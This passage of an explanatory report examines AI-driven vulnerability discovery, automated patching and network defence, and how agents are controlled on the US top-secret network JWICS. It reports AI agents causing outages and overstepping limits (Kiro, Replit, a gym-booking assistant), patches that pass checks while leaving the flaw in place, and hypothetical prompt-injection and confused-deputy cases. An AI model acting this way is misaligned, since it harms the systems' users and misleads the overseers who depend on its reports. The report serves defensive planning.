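Sorting flaws by risk works less well if attackers can combine minor ones. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, and Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could chain several low-severity bugs into one serious exploit. A defender with the same model can look for those chains and fix the flaws that make them possible. An agency without one may leave hundreds of seemingly harmless flaws unpatched, even though an attacker needs only a few that work together.

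### Inventories and old software

Cossa put inventories first because extra capacity does not help with a machine that nobody knows about. Three of CISA's four questions are about the flaw, so one expert can answer them for the whole government. The fourth, whether outsiders can reach the affected system, depends on each agency's own network. The new deadlines make inventories more urgent, because an agency that spends two days of a three-day deadline finding out where it runs a product has one day left to patch it.

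CISA's directive therefore requires agencies to identify and label everything they manage or expose to the internet, and to confirm their public addresses every three months. Tenable argues that organisations that already track their equipment continuously will find the directive much easier to follow. Tenable sells software for this, but its argument is hard to dispute.

Cossa also wanted agencies to know the age of their software, because its maker may have stopped supporting it. When someone finds a flaw in an unsupported product, nobody is left to write the patch, so unpatched flaws accumulate. AI makes this worse because it is good at searching old code. Stamos described a flaw in Linux, the operating system on many servers, that people had overlooked for years until an AI system found it. Linux has maintainers who can fix such flaws, but an abandoned program may have flaws just as old,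 and attackers can search for them with the same tools.

An agency can replace such software, cut it off from other systems or accept the risk. Replacement is slow in government. At the Tampa conference, Grimsley, of Transportation Command, described waiting a year for proposals to fill one gap and spending another year on testing, according to Shrader. Five years after the original request, industry had already built the product and put it into use. That is an extreme case, but an agency that began replacing an old system in August 2026 could easily still be working on it when Cossa's two years end.

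### Whether software ends up safer

Anthropic believes that AI will eventually make software much safer, because developers will use it to catch flaws before release and the flaws in existing products will gradually run out. The company accepts that a dangerous period will come first, while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Mandia and Stamos agree about the danger, but they disagree with Anthropic about how long that period will last and whether software will become safer without a much larger effort.

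The best evidence for optimism comes from well-maintained products. Mozilla found 271 flaws and fixed all of them. Repeated searches of curl have turned up little of importance, which suggests that a program's serious flaws can run low if people keep looking for them and fixing them. Anthropic's discoveries have also led to less damage than its warnings implied. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic.

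That last figure is only partly reassuring. It covers flaws in the public catalogue, many of which were listed after the maker had a chance to write a patch, and Glasswing was meant to keep the rate of attack on those low. It excludes the thousands of findings that Anthropic has not published and any flaws that attackers found for themselves. It also covers a period when few people had models this good. Stamos warned that once freely available Chinese models caught up with the American ones, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the skills of an elite researcher.

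The benefits will also arrive unevenly. A browser maker with its own engineers gets safer within weeks, but a government network full of other companies' products has to wait for those companies to write patches and for its own staff to install them. Until then, attackers could use any published flaw in those products to get in. For systems like those Cossa and Greenwell look after, the next year or two will probably favour attackers, even if Anthropic is right about what happens after that.

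Stamos doubts that patching can ever fix all the flaws. Much of the world's basic software is written in older programming languages, such as C, that do not stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it should use. Most of the flaws named on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors of this kind. If better models keep finding them, Stamos thinks the only lasting answer may be to rebuild that software in safer languages. Stamos said in March that nobody was doing this, and it would take far longer than two years.

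## Automated defence and the risk of thousands of machine-made changes

Agencies have more patches than their staff can install, so the officials in Tampa wanted software to do more of the work. Software can safely block some intruders on its own if people decide beforehand what it may do. Automatic repair is improving fast, but in a February 2026 test, about a fifth of the best tools' patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Cossa had good reason to worry about machines making thousands of changes in a short time.

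Chatelain's "pacemaker" and Bradley's defensive agents would stop an intruder already inside a network. Greenwell's dynamic patching and the DIA's patching agent would fix flaws before anyone gets in. All four require software to notice something, decide what it means and act.

### What a network can do in a microsecond

Detection starts with telemetry, which software can compare with patterns from known attacks. Software can also learn what normal activity looks like and flag anything unusual. GovCIO Media & Research reports that the NGA is keeping human oversight as it begins to use AI for detection. Bradley wants access decisions to take account of a device's health, location and behaviour. According to Breaking Defense, Bradley said future defences cannot depend on people reading logs by hand during a crisis.

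Chatelain's figure of microseconds rules out large language models and also limits where the decision can happen. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 metres in a microsecond, so a round trip in that time can reach only 100 metres away. A sensor in Tampa that queries a server in Washington will wait at least 13 milliseconds, or 13,000 microseconds, even if the server answers instantly. A response within microseconds therefore has to happen locally, usually in the device that detected the problem, under a rule that someone approved earlier. A network switch can drop traffic that matches such a rule, but there is no time for a person to review the decision first.

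A pacemaker works the same way, but it monitors only one signal and makes one small correction. A network defence has to choose between many responses, some of which could do more damage than the intruder.

Few defences need to act within microseconds. The quickest ARTEX intrusions that the FBI described took just under three hours, so a system that met Bradley's goal of detecting a break-in within minutes would have caught them. Single steps, such as testing a stolen password, can be much faster, and simple local rules suit those. The microseconds may just be a vivid way of saying "without waiting for a person", since Shrader contrasts that speed with waiting for people to sort through the alerts.

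### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a network produces a billion events a day and its detector wrongly flags one harmless event in a million. Even such an excellent detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. If software acted on every alarm, it would take about 1,000 wrong actions a day. If the detector also caught ten real attacks that day, only about 1% of the software's actions would be right.

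How much this matters depends on the action. Blocking 1,000 connections for five minutes each adds up to 83 hours of lost connections, but spread across a large organisation, many users would hardly notice. Shutting down 1,000 servers that each take two hours to restore causes 2,000 hours of downtime, which Greenwell says DISA cannot tolerate.

False alarms also tend to come in clusters. A new version of an office program might look suspicious on every machine that installs it, and an automatic defence could isolate them all within a minute. An attacker who worked out what triggers the response could set it off deliberately to cut users off from the network.

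A large language model could check the alarms before the software takes any serious action. Checking every event would be too expensive. At an assumed 100 tokens per event and $1 per million tokens, reading a billion events a day would cost $100,000 a day, while reading only the thousand or so alarms would cost about $10, even at 10,000 tokens each. These costs favour using small detectors to monitor every event and take mild, temporary action, and leaving decisions about drastic action to a slower model or a person.

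### The Army's version

The US Army has published a fairly detailed plan for automated defence. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes Project Griffin, a pilot for agents that would read the Army's network sensors and act on what they find. The agents would work through security tools such as Microsoft Defender and would initially be able to take seven kinds of action, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching.

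Administrators would set the "confidence thresholds" that the system must meet before it takes each level of action. The Army also wants a record of every action, a function that reverses the agents' commands, and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds.

An agent that made one change every millisecond would complete 5,000 changes in the five seconds it took somebody to stop it. The kill switch can prevent only later changes, so the Army is relying on the undo function to reverse those already made. Some actions have effects that no command can reverse. For example, if the system blocked a connection, a warning might never reach a commander.

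In August 2026 the Army was still asking companies for proposals. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. Pugh acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions. The Army also wants to let Panoptic Junction, an existing tool that identifies threats, act against them. By October Army Cyber Command had "mapped out" an entire network defence team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

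Defensive agents are also new targets for attackers. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, said that vulnerable agents roaming its networks would make matters worse. An intruder who took control of an agent with permission to isolate any machine could disconnect whichever machines they chose.

### Patching without stopping

Greenwell wants products that can take patches while they run. Linux, for example, can already do this by loading corrected code into memory and redirecting the running system to it. This works well for small fixes but badly for those that change how a program stores its data. An agency that runs several copies of a service can instead patch them one at a time while the others keep running. That works for almost any patch, but the agency has to pay for spare machines, and the old and new versions have to work side by side during the update.

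The DIA's pilot agent platform scans systems and patches flaws, and it also documents which protections each system inherits from the platform it runs on. This is part of the paperwork officials need before they authorise a system, a process that Mathew thinks has become a box-ticking exercise. The DIA hopes to replace much of it with a live view of each system's risks.

Shrader's account of the pilot seems to be the only public one. It gives no results and does not include whether a person approves each patch. "Patches flaws" could mean that the agent installs patches from software companies, changes unsafe settings or writes new code. Agencies rarely have the source code of the commercial products they use, so the agent probably does mostly the first two, which are much less risky than writing code.

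Letting the same agent repair a flaw and record the repair creates a further risk, because if the repair fails and the agent doesn't detect the failure, it will record the flaw as fixed. An agency could guard against this by having a separate tool check the agent's repairs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of fully automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency) and its health counterpart. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team had $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in AI model credits.

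The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including curl and the network analysis tool Wireshark. In some tasks a system searched a whole program, and in others it checked a recent change. The system had to find a flaw, prove it with an input that made the program misbehave, and write a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything. A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Late answers earned as little as half of those points, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

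Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They therefore patched 80% of the planted flaws they found and 68% of all the planted flaws, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit patches. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's first count and 25 by a later one, and patched about half of them.

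DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but this understates the cost of a repair because it counts every successful submission, including simple verdicts on whether a bug report was valid. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, also from DARPA, gives total spending of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one system patched. That overstates the cost because seven teams were duplicating one another's work. Even at the higher figure, automatic repair is cheap compared with a serious break-in.

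Reliability decided the result more than skill did. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 393 points, and the runner-up scored 219. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a detailed analysis of the final, attributes most of the gap between teams to systems that stopped working. Two strong competitors fell behind, probably after Wireshark's test files, about a terabyte in all, filled their disks. Another system's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Even the winner failed on every task from one Java project while its status signals continued to show activity. An agency that relied on such a system might not notice that part of it had stopped working.

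Many of those who wrote the analysis belonged to Team Atlanta, though the competition's organisers were also co-authors and supplied the data.

### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Software that checks patches automatically usually rebuilds the program, runs its existing tests and repeats the input that caused the crash. A patch can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that even systems with high accuracy in the final got 16–21% of their patches wrong in this way. They also gave the same flaws to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using a 2025 model. Experts read the patches that passed the checks and found that 38% were wrong.

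Newer models do better. For *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta gave the 63 flaws to ten combinations of agent and model and reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 flaws. In September, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) published a harder test, *PatchBench*, which tried 11 agents on 213 flaws. The best agent stopped the original crash in 97% of tasks but actually fixed the flaw in only 59%.

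| Test | Agent | Passed the automatic check | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 63 flaws | Claude Code with a 2025 model | 84% | 52% |
| Team Atlanta, the same 63 flaws | Best combinations, February 2026 | About 89% | About 71% |
| Shen and colleagues, 213 flaws | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% (original crash only) | 59% |

The test in the last row was harder, so the drop does not mean that agents got worse. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lay away from the point where the program crashed, and altered the code so that models could not repeat a patch from their training data. On an older set of public flaws, about 25% of agents' patches had closely resembled the developers' original patches. *Prism* (2026) describes a newer repair system that also did worse on harder flaws. The system fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, but only 13 of the 21 whose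 location was hard to find.

The most common mistake was to block the crash where it appeared and leave its cause alone. Other inputs could then still reach the same flaw. Some agents removed the code that crashed. In one task, the flaw was in nDPI, a program that identifies network traffic, and the agent deleted the code that extracts details of encrypted connections. The program no longer crashed on the test input, but anyone using it to watch for intruders would have lost those details.

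When Shen and colleagues raised the budget per task from $5 to $25, the best agent's score rose only from 59% to about 62%. Team Atlanta found a more helpful method, which was to have another agent choose between several patches for the same flaw. This usually did better than any single agent. Three candidate patches were enough to get most of the benefit, at roughly three times the computing cost.

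1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) is more pessimistic. The company, which sells password security, found that when models had background information of mixed accuracy, only 26% of their patches removed the flaw without side effects. About half left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, and a fifth fixed it but changed how the application behaved. The researchers concluded that unreviewed AI patches do more harm than good on average.

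*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) similarly argues that a patch that stops the known crash but damages a feature is worse than no patch, because people believe the flaw is gone. That is true if the agency then closes the case. But when attackers are already using a particular exploit, a crude patch that blocks it may be worth having for a few days, if someone records it as temporary and keeps looking for a proper fix.

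People have also used such patches in real software. OSS-Fuzz is a service that searches open-source programs for flaws by feeding them unusual inputs. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* reports on an agent that produced plausible patches for 61–72% of past flaws and did about as well on unpatched ones. Maintainers merged several of its patches into widely used projects. This is good evidence that agents can save maintainers work, but not much evidence about patches that go straight into a live system.

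### What Cossa was worried about

A wrong patch that would be a nuisance on one machine can cause an outage if an agent installs it on every machine it manages. It may also break other systems that depend on those machines. Cossa told the panel that change management helps agencies see such effects in advance, which is why Cossa wants to automate parts of it along with the repairs.

The best-known example of a fast change going wrong is an update from the security company CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software protects computers against hackers. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a new file that Falcon used to recognise certain attacks. The file referred to 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20 and tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have touched. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, this crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time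 they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

The case fits Cossa's warning closely, although no AI agent was involved. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, but it sent these smaller files to everyone at once because they were meant to counter new threats quickly. Its automatic checker for the files had a bug and approved the faulty one. Automated change management can fail in the same way and approve the same mistake thousands of times.

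AI agents have caused smaller outages. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. This interrupted a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access settings and said that any tool could have caused the same problem. That is a fair point, but Amazon afterwards required a colleague's review for this kind of access, which supports Cossa's case for controls on changes.

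### Ways to slow a change down

In a staged release, an agency installs a change on a few machines and watches them before continuing. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed roughly 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The delay is usually acceptable for a patch. Testing a patch on 1% of machines for an hour and then on 10% for another four would delay the full release by five hours, a small part of CISA's tightest deadline of three days. Five hours would be far too long to wait before blocking an intruder.

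Staged release works best for mistakes that show up quickly. Crashes will show up within minutes, but a patch that produces wrong answers without crashing anything could pass every stage. Shen and colleagues suggest running the old and new versions on the same harmless inputs and comparing the results. This would catch many of these errors, but it can also raise false alarms, because a correct patch sometimes has to change what a program does.

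Rollback means returning a system to its earlier state. Keeping that option slows changes only a little, but the agency has to save the earlier state first and store it where the agent cannot delete it. Rolling back a patch also brings back the flaw it fixed. The machine has to be working well enough to carry out the command, which is why withdrawing CrowdStrike's file did not fix many of the computers that had already crashed. People also need to test rollback themselves. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted an investor's live database and reported that it could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

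Human approval takes the most time. If an agent proposes 1,000 changes a day and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take 50 hours, a full working day for about six people. Three minutes is also too short to find the kind of error that experts found in Team Atlanta's patches. SRLabs, a security research firm, warns that when output grows faster than people can check it, teams start to focus on closing items.

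Agencies can reduce the load by approving some types of change in advance. For example, an agency could let a supplier's patch install automatically on a test machine but require a person to approve changes to the servers that control user accounts. The Army is automating some of the work that comes before approval. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the project, which went live on 23 October, speeds up the accreditation of companies' software, and that the Army plans to add leading AI models to the security testing.

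The people who approve the remaining changes will be under pressure, especially during an attack. Bradley told the conference that as defences improve, attackers will increasingly aim at "human frailty", including exhaustion. A tired reviewer with hundreds of urgent requests to approve would be an obvious target.

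## The shared secret network and the limits on agents inside it

Mathew warned about the agencies' own agents on JWICS, the top-secret network that the DIA runs. JWICS has no direct connection to the public internet, which keeps out most of the attackers described so far. But the agencies are putting AI on the network, and most of the controls meant to limit their agents are still only planned.

### What JWICS carries

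JWICS began in the 1990s as a secure videoconferencing system, according to FedTech's *Q&A* (2022), an interview with Cossa, then the DIA's CIO. It now also carries top-secret documents and messages. President Obama used it to watch live video of the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA details push to modernize top-secret network* (2021). By 2023 it had over a million users, Cossa told Breaking Defense (2023).

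People normally use JWICS in guarded rooms where phones aren't allowed, and its traffic between sites is encrypted. A top-secret clearance doesn't give access to everything on the network, because much of the material is in compartments that each require separate permission.

Mathew's figure of roughly 600 connected organisations presumably includes military commands and the offices of other government departments, since there are only 18 intelligence agencies. A million users would average about 1,700 per organisation. Because of the compartments, an agent in one organisation could not automatically read the others' files.

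The figure is more useful as a count of places where something could go wrong. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of deploying a badly configured agent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such agent on the network in a given year would be 99.8%. Even at 0.1% each, it would be about 45%.

Outsiders can't tell how well the network would cope, because the results of the DIA inspector general's audit of its resilience and security are classified. *Audit of DIA’s Modernization of the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System* (DIA Office of the Inspector General, 2023), the published summary, gives only the audit's purpose.

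### The AI already on it

The DIA's chatbot, ChatDIA, was the first of its kind on JWICS. The agency introduced it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it that December, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*. Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, wants to connect the agency's AI applications to one another and build agents from them. He said the DIA was moving "very rapidly" towards "agents in the classified fabric".

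Agents would need access to data and tools, and the DIA has begun to provide it. In August 2026 Kinney's team was partway through a 90-day push to build an AI platform for the whole agency, which users would reach through ChatDIA, according to AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026). The team was also opening some old datasets to AI models through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside data and software. Kinney expects analysts to build their own agents one day.

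That last plan would greatly increase both the number of agents and the number of people configuring them. The DIA requires basic AI training, according to War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, but configuring an agent's permissions safely takes more than basic training.

The agencies are also under orders to buy AI faster and work more closely with companies. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports that the orders came in a presidential memorandum in June. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, promised to "take smart risks" and "course correct as we go".

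### How one mistake could spread

The accounts of the panel give no example of the cascade that Mathew feared, but an invented one shows how it might happen:

1. An agent that can search several databases summarises recent reports about a foreign airfield. It mistakes an old photograph of missile launchers for a new one.
2. The agent saves its summary in a shared database under its agency's name.
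3. A second organisation's agent finds the summary and repeats the claim in its own report, without the photograph.
4. A third organisation's software finds the same claim in reports from two agencies, treats it as confirmed and issues an alert.
5. Commanders move aircraft, or an automated system redirects a satellite, because of the alert.

An enemy could start the same chain deliberately through prompt injection, which means planting text that an AI model will treat as an instruction. The first agent would then report what the enemy wanted.

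Intelligence analysts already know that two reports that seem independent can come from the same source. Agents would make this problem worse by repeating claims faster than anyone can trace them. GovCIO Media & Research reports that the DIA's director, Adams, has asked industry for systems that flag when satellite images, social media and shipping data agree. Such a system would be valuable if the sources were independent, but if they shared one agent's error, it could present that error as a confident finding.

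Human checks help partly because people make different mistakes. If three reviewers each independently catch nine errors in ten, only one error in 1,000 gets past all of them. Three agents running on the same model may well misread the same photograph in the same way, and then the second and third checks add almost nothing.

A cascade could also start with a technical change, such as a faulty patch that an agent installs on many machines. Automation on JWICS is not new. *DIA CIO Calls for Adoption of Agile, Data-Centric Modernization Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Mathew led the network's modernisation before he became CIO, and that the DIA automated more than 700 manual processes under his leadership. Ordinary automation follows fixed steps, so engineers can work out beforehand what it will do with bad input, which is much harder to do with an agent.

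Mathew's worry is reasonable given how JWICS and AI agents work, but there is no public record of an agent causing a cascade there.

### How much the separation protects

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, the Claude models in Anthropic's tests and the criminals using ARTEX all reached their victims over the internet. None of them could have reached JWICS that way. An outside agent also has to keep exchanging messages with its model, which usually runs in a distant data centre, and it can't do so if it cannot send messages out. This isolation is strong protection, but it leaves four ways in.

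JWICS runs commercial software, and someone has to bring in every update from outside. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Code like that would normally wait for outside instructions, which would probably never arrive on JWICS. An AI agent could do more without instructions, but it would need a model to run on. It could bring a small model with it or, if it stole the right credentials, use one that the agencies had already installed. JWICS had no installed model for an agent to use before ChatDIA. This is speculation, and there is no public case of an agent doing this.

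Analysts need news, images and reports from less secret networks, so files constantly move up into JWICS. Devices called guards inspect these files. A guard can look for malicious code, but a prompt injection may look like an ordinary sentence in a news article. Equipment that lets data travel only inwards would make it hard for a misled agent to send secrets out, but would not stop it from writing false reports or deleting files inside. People also carry data across by hand. In 2008 Agent.btz, a worm that spread on USB sticks, got into US classified networks, reportedly including JWICS, and the military spent more than a year removing it.

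Most publicly known leaks from JWICS came from people who had permission to use it. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician, read intelligence through his valid account and posted it on the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. At first he typed the documents out by hand. Someone with similar access could ask a capable agent to find and summarise the most valuable material.

**The agencies' own agents.** These start inside the network, so the separation does nothing to stop them.

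The physical barrier may also become less important. Adams wants a "virtual SCIF", a cloud service that would let people do top-secret work from more places with the same assurance as a guarded room. Its security would depend even more on checking who or what is making each request.

### Why agents strain zero trust

Zero trust means checking every request, whereas an older approach defends the network's edge and trusts most of what is inside. When an analyst opens a document under zero trust, software might check the analyst's identity, the state of the computer and the document's restrictions, then check them again for the next document.

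Zero trust relies on least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access a task requires. According to Breaking Defense, Cossa told the conference that the use of agents had led agencies away from this rule and towards giving an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently".

The two ideas do not strictly contradict each other, because least privilege allows an agent broad access if it needs it. But nobody knows beforehand what the agent will need. An agency can list what a payroll clerk uses because the job changes slowly, whereas an agent decides what to do as it works and may need a database that nobody expected.

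An agency can grant an agent all the access it might need at the start, which is simple but gives it far too much. Or it can grant access step by step as the agent requests it. An agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, so software has to make most of these decisions, and it needs information on which agent is making the request, for whom and why.

### A birth certificate and a work permit

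The usual way to build the common identity system that Cossa wants is to give each agent its own public and secret key. A trusted office signs a certificate that links the public key to the agent's name and owner. When the agent requests a document, the system sends it a random number to sign with its secret key. Anyone with the certificate can check the signature, and because the number is new each time, a thief can't reuse an old signature.

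The system has to be shared because organisations on JWICS need to recognise one another's agents. If each pair of 600 organisations made its own agreement, there would be 179,700 agreements, whereas one shared service would need 600 connections.

An agent needs a fixed record of its origin, which Breaking Defense compares to a "digital birth certificate", and temporary permissions that state what it may do. Cossa calls these permissions "fine-grain entitlements". For example, a rule might let an agent read a document only if the agent's owner has the right clearance, the document concerns the assigned topic and the task is still open.

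Such rules work only if the data is labeled accurately. According to Shrader, Mathew wants a document's origin to determine who and what may use it, with access denied by default. That will be difficult for the old datasets that Kinney's team is opening to AI models, because the people who built them did not design them for agents.

A shared identity service also creates a new target. The OpenAI agents got much of their power by taking over a single internal service that many agents used. An intruder who controlled the identity service could issue valid certificates to hostile agents. If the service failed, agents and people across the network might lose access at once. The service would also depend on digital signatures, so Mathew's call for post-quantum encryption applies to it as well.

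### Two agents with the same task

Suppose an analyst who can read 200,000 documents and write to five shared databases wants a summary of this week's 60 reports about one port. An agent that uses the analyst's login inherits all of that access, while an agent given a credential for this task alone does not.

| | Inherits the analyst's access | Limited to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Documents it can read | 200,000 | 60 |
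| Where it can write | Five shared databases | One draft folder |
| How long the credential lasts | 12 hours | 15 minutes |
| Most it could copy, at ten documents a second | All 200,000, in about five and a half hours | All 60, in six seconds |

One of the 60 reports contains a planted instruction to collect everything about a particular informant and put it in a shared database. If the first agent obeys, all its requests succeed because the analyst has permission to read those files and write to that database, and the log records them as permitted actions by a trusted user.

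The system refuses the second agent's first request for a document outside the 60. The refusal can also set off an alarm, since an agent summarising reports about a port has no reason to look for an informant. Tight permissions thus make some misbehaviour less harmful and easier to notice. But the second agent can still write a false summary of the 60 reports, and the analyst may believe it.

The limited agent is also more work to set up. If 1,000 analysts each started 20 such tasks a day, they would need 20,000 credentials. At a minute each, issuing them would take 333 hours, a day's work for about 42 people. Software would have to issue most of them under rules written in advance, and hard cases would still go to a person.

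If the process is slow, people will look for ways round it, most obviously by giving agents broad access once and never reviewing it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, describes a hypothetical case that begins this way. A company gives a purchasing agent wide access "to reduce friction". An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments.

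### How far the controls have got

By early December there was no public report that the intelligence community had begun the autumn trials Cossa planned for its identity service. That is weak evidence of a delay, because agencies have little reason to announce trials on secret networks.

The Pentagon's parallel project is easier to follow and at an early stage. DISA has until September 2027 to provide an identity system for the wider department, according to *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026). In November, DISA was still asking companies for a prototype. The existing system has scattered directories of users, and a tool that connects the armed services' separate systems causes "severe latency". Its older permission rules also can't take changing circumstances into account, which step-by-step access for agents requires.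 The new system will cover networks only up to the secret level, so it won't include JWICS.

Civilian agencies have similar problems. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) that 17 of 22 had not fully addressed federal guidance in their zero trust plans. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things. After a reported breach of the Air Force's main cloud platform, Bernstein (2026) wrote in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* that experts consider zero trust a moving target.

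The DIA gave itself 90 days to build an AI platform, while DISA has until late 2027 to modernise identity on less secret networks. Unless the intelligence community delivers its own identity service much faster than that, agents could be working on JWICS before the service can identify them.

Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, the CIO of US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, told the Tampa conference that the command was building a registry of every AI model in its environment. She said the registry would include when someone last used each model and that the command was linking it to access controls. This would help the command find forgotten models, but it isn't enough to control agents, because many agents can run on one model. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the message board, for example, ran on two models.

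The Five Eyes guidance recommends that operators keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that aren't listed. This would catch many of the "shadow AI agents" Mathew warned about, but not those that use an employee's login. The guidance also notes that some agents can create sub-agents, so a registry updated by hand would soon be out of date.

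### What a valid identity cannot prevent

An identity check can confirm which agent is making a request and that the agent has permission to make it, but not whether the request is a good idea.

The guidance gives an example similar to the DIA's patching pilot. An organisation lets an agent install patches and gives it broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them.

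Better permissions can solve part of this problem. The system could check the employee's rights as well as the agent's, and allow only what both may do. The guidance also recommends keeping agents where they cannot alter logs. Neither measure would help if the employee were a senior administrator, or if the harmful act were part of the agent's normal job.

Agents can also cause harm without anyone being malicious. In another of the guidance's examples, an agent meant to keep a system running blocks security updates because they require a restart. DISA should take that example seriously, given Greenwell's worry about downtime. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a real, much smaller case in Australia. An AI assistant booking gym classes for its user changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed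 another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

Combining documents creates a further problem on secret networks. An agent may have permission to read 50 documents that reveal little separately but together identify an informant. Each request would pass the permission check, but the agent's summary would be more sensitive than any of its sources.

For these cases the guidance relies on supervision. People should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Operators should also compare what an agent says it intends with what it does. Adm. Bradley advised the conference to use layered defences and enforce need-to-know restrictions on the data itself to limit the damage from one person's mistake, and the same restrictions would limit the damage from an agent's mistake.

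The guidance's strictest advice is the hardest to reconcile with the DIA's plans. It tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Almost everything on JWICS is sensitive, so taken literally, the advice would rule out nearly any useful agent there. The National Security Agency, one of the 18 intelligence organisations, helped write the guidance, which CISA (2026) released on 1 May, about a month before the president told the intelligence community to adopt AI faster.

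A looser reading would allow agents on JWICS if each had little access and could do little harm. Similar Australian advice on using agents in cyber defence is to isolate them and give them more autonomy only as confidence in them grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. An agent that drafts summaries for an analyst to check would be a sensible start. The DIA's pilot agent already does the much riskier job of patching flaws, but Shrader does not specify which network it runs on.
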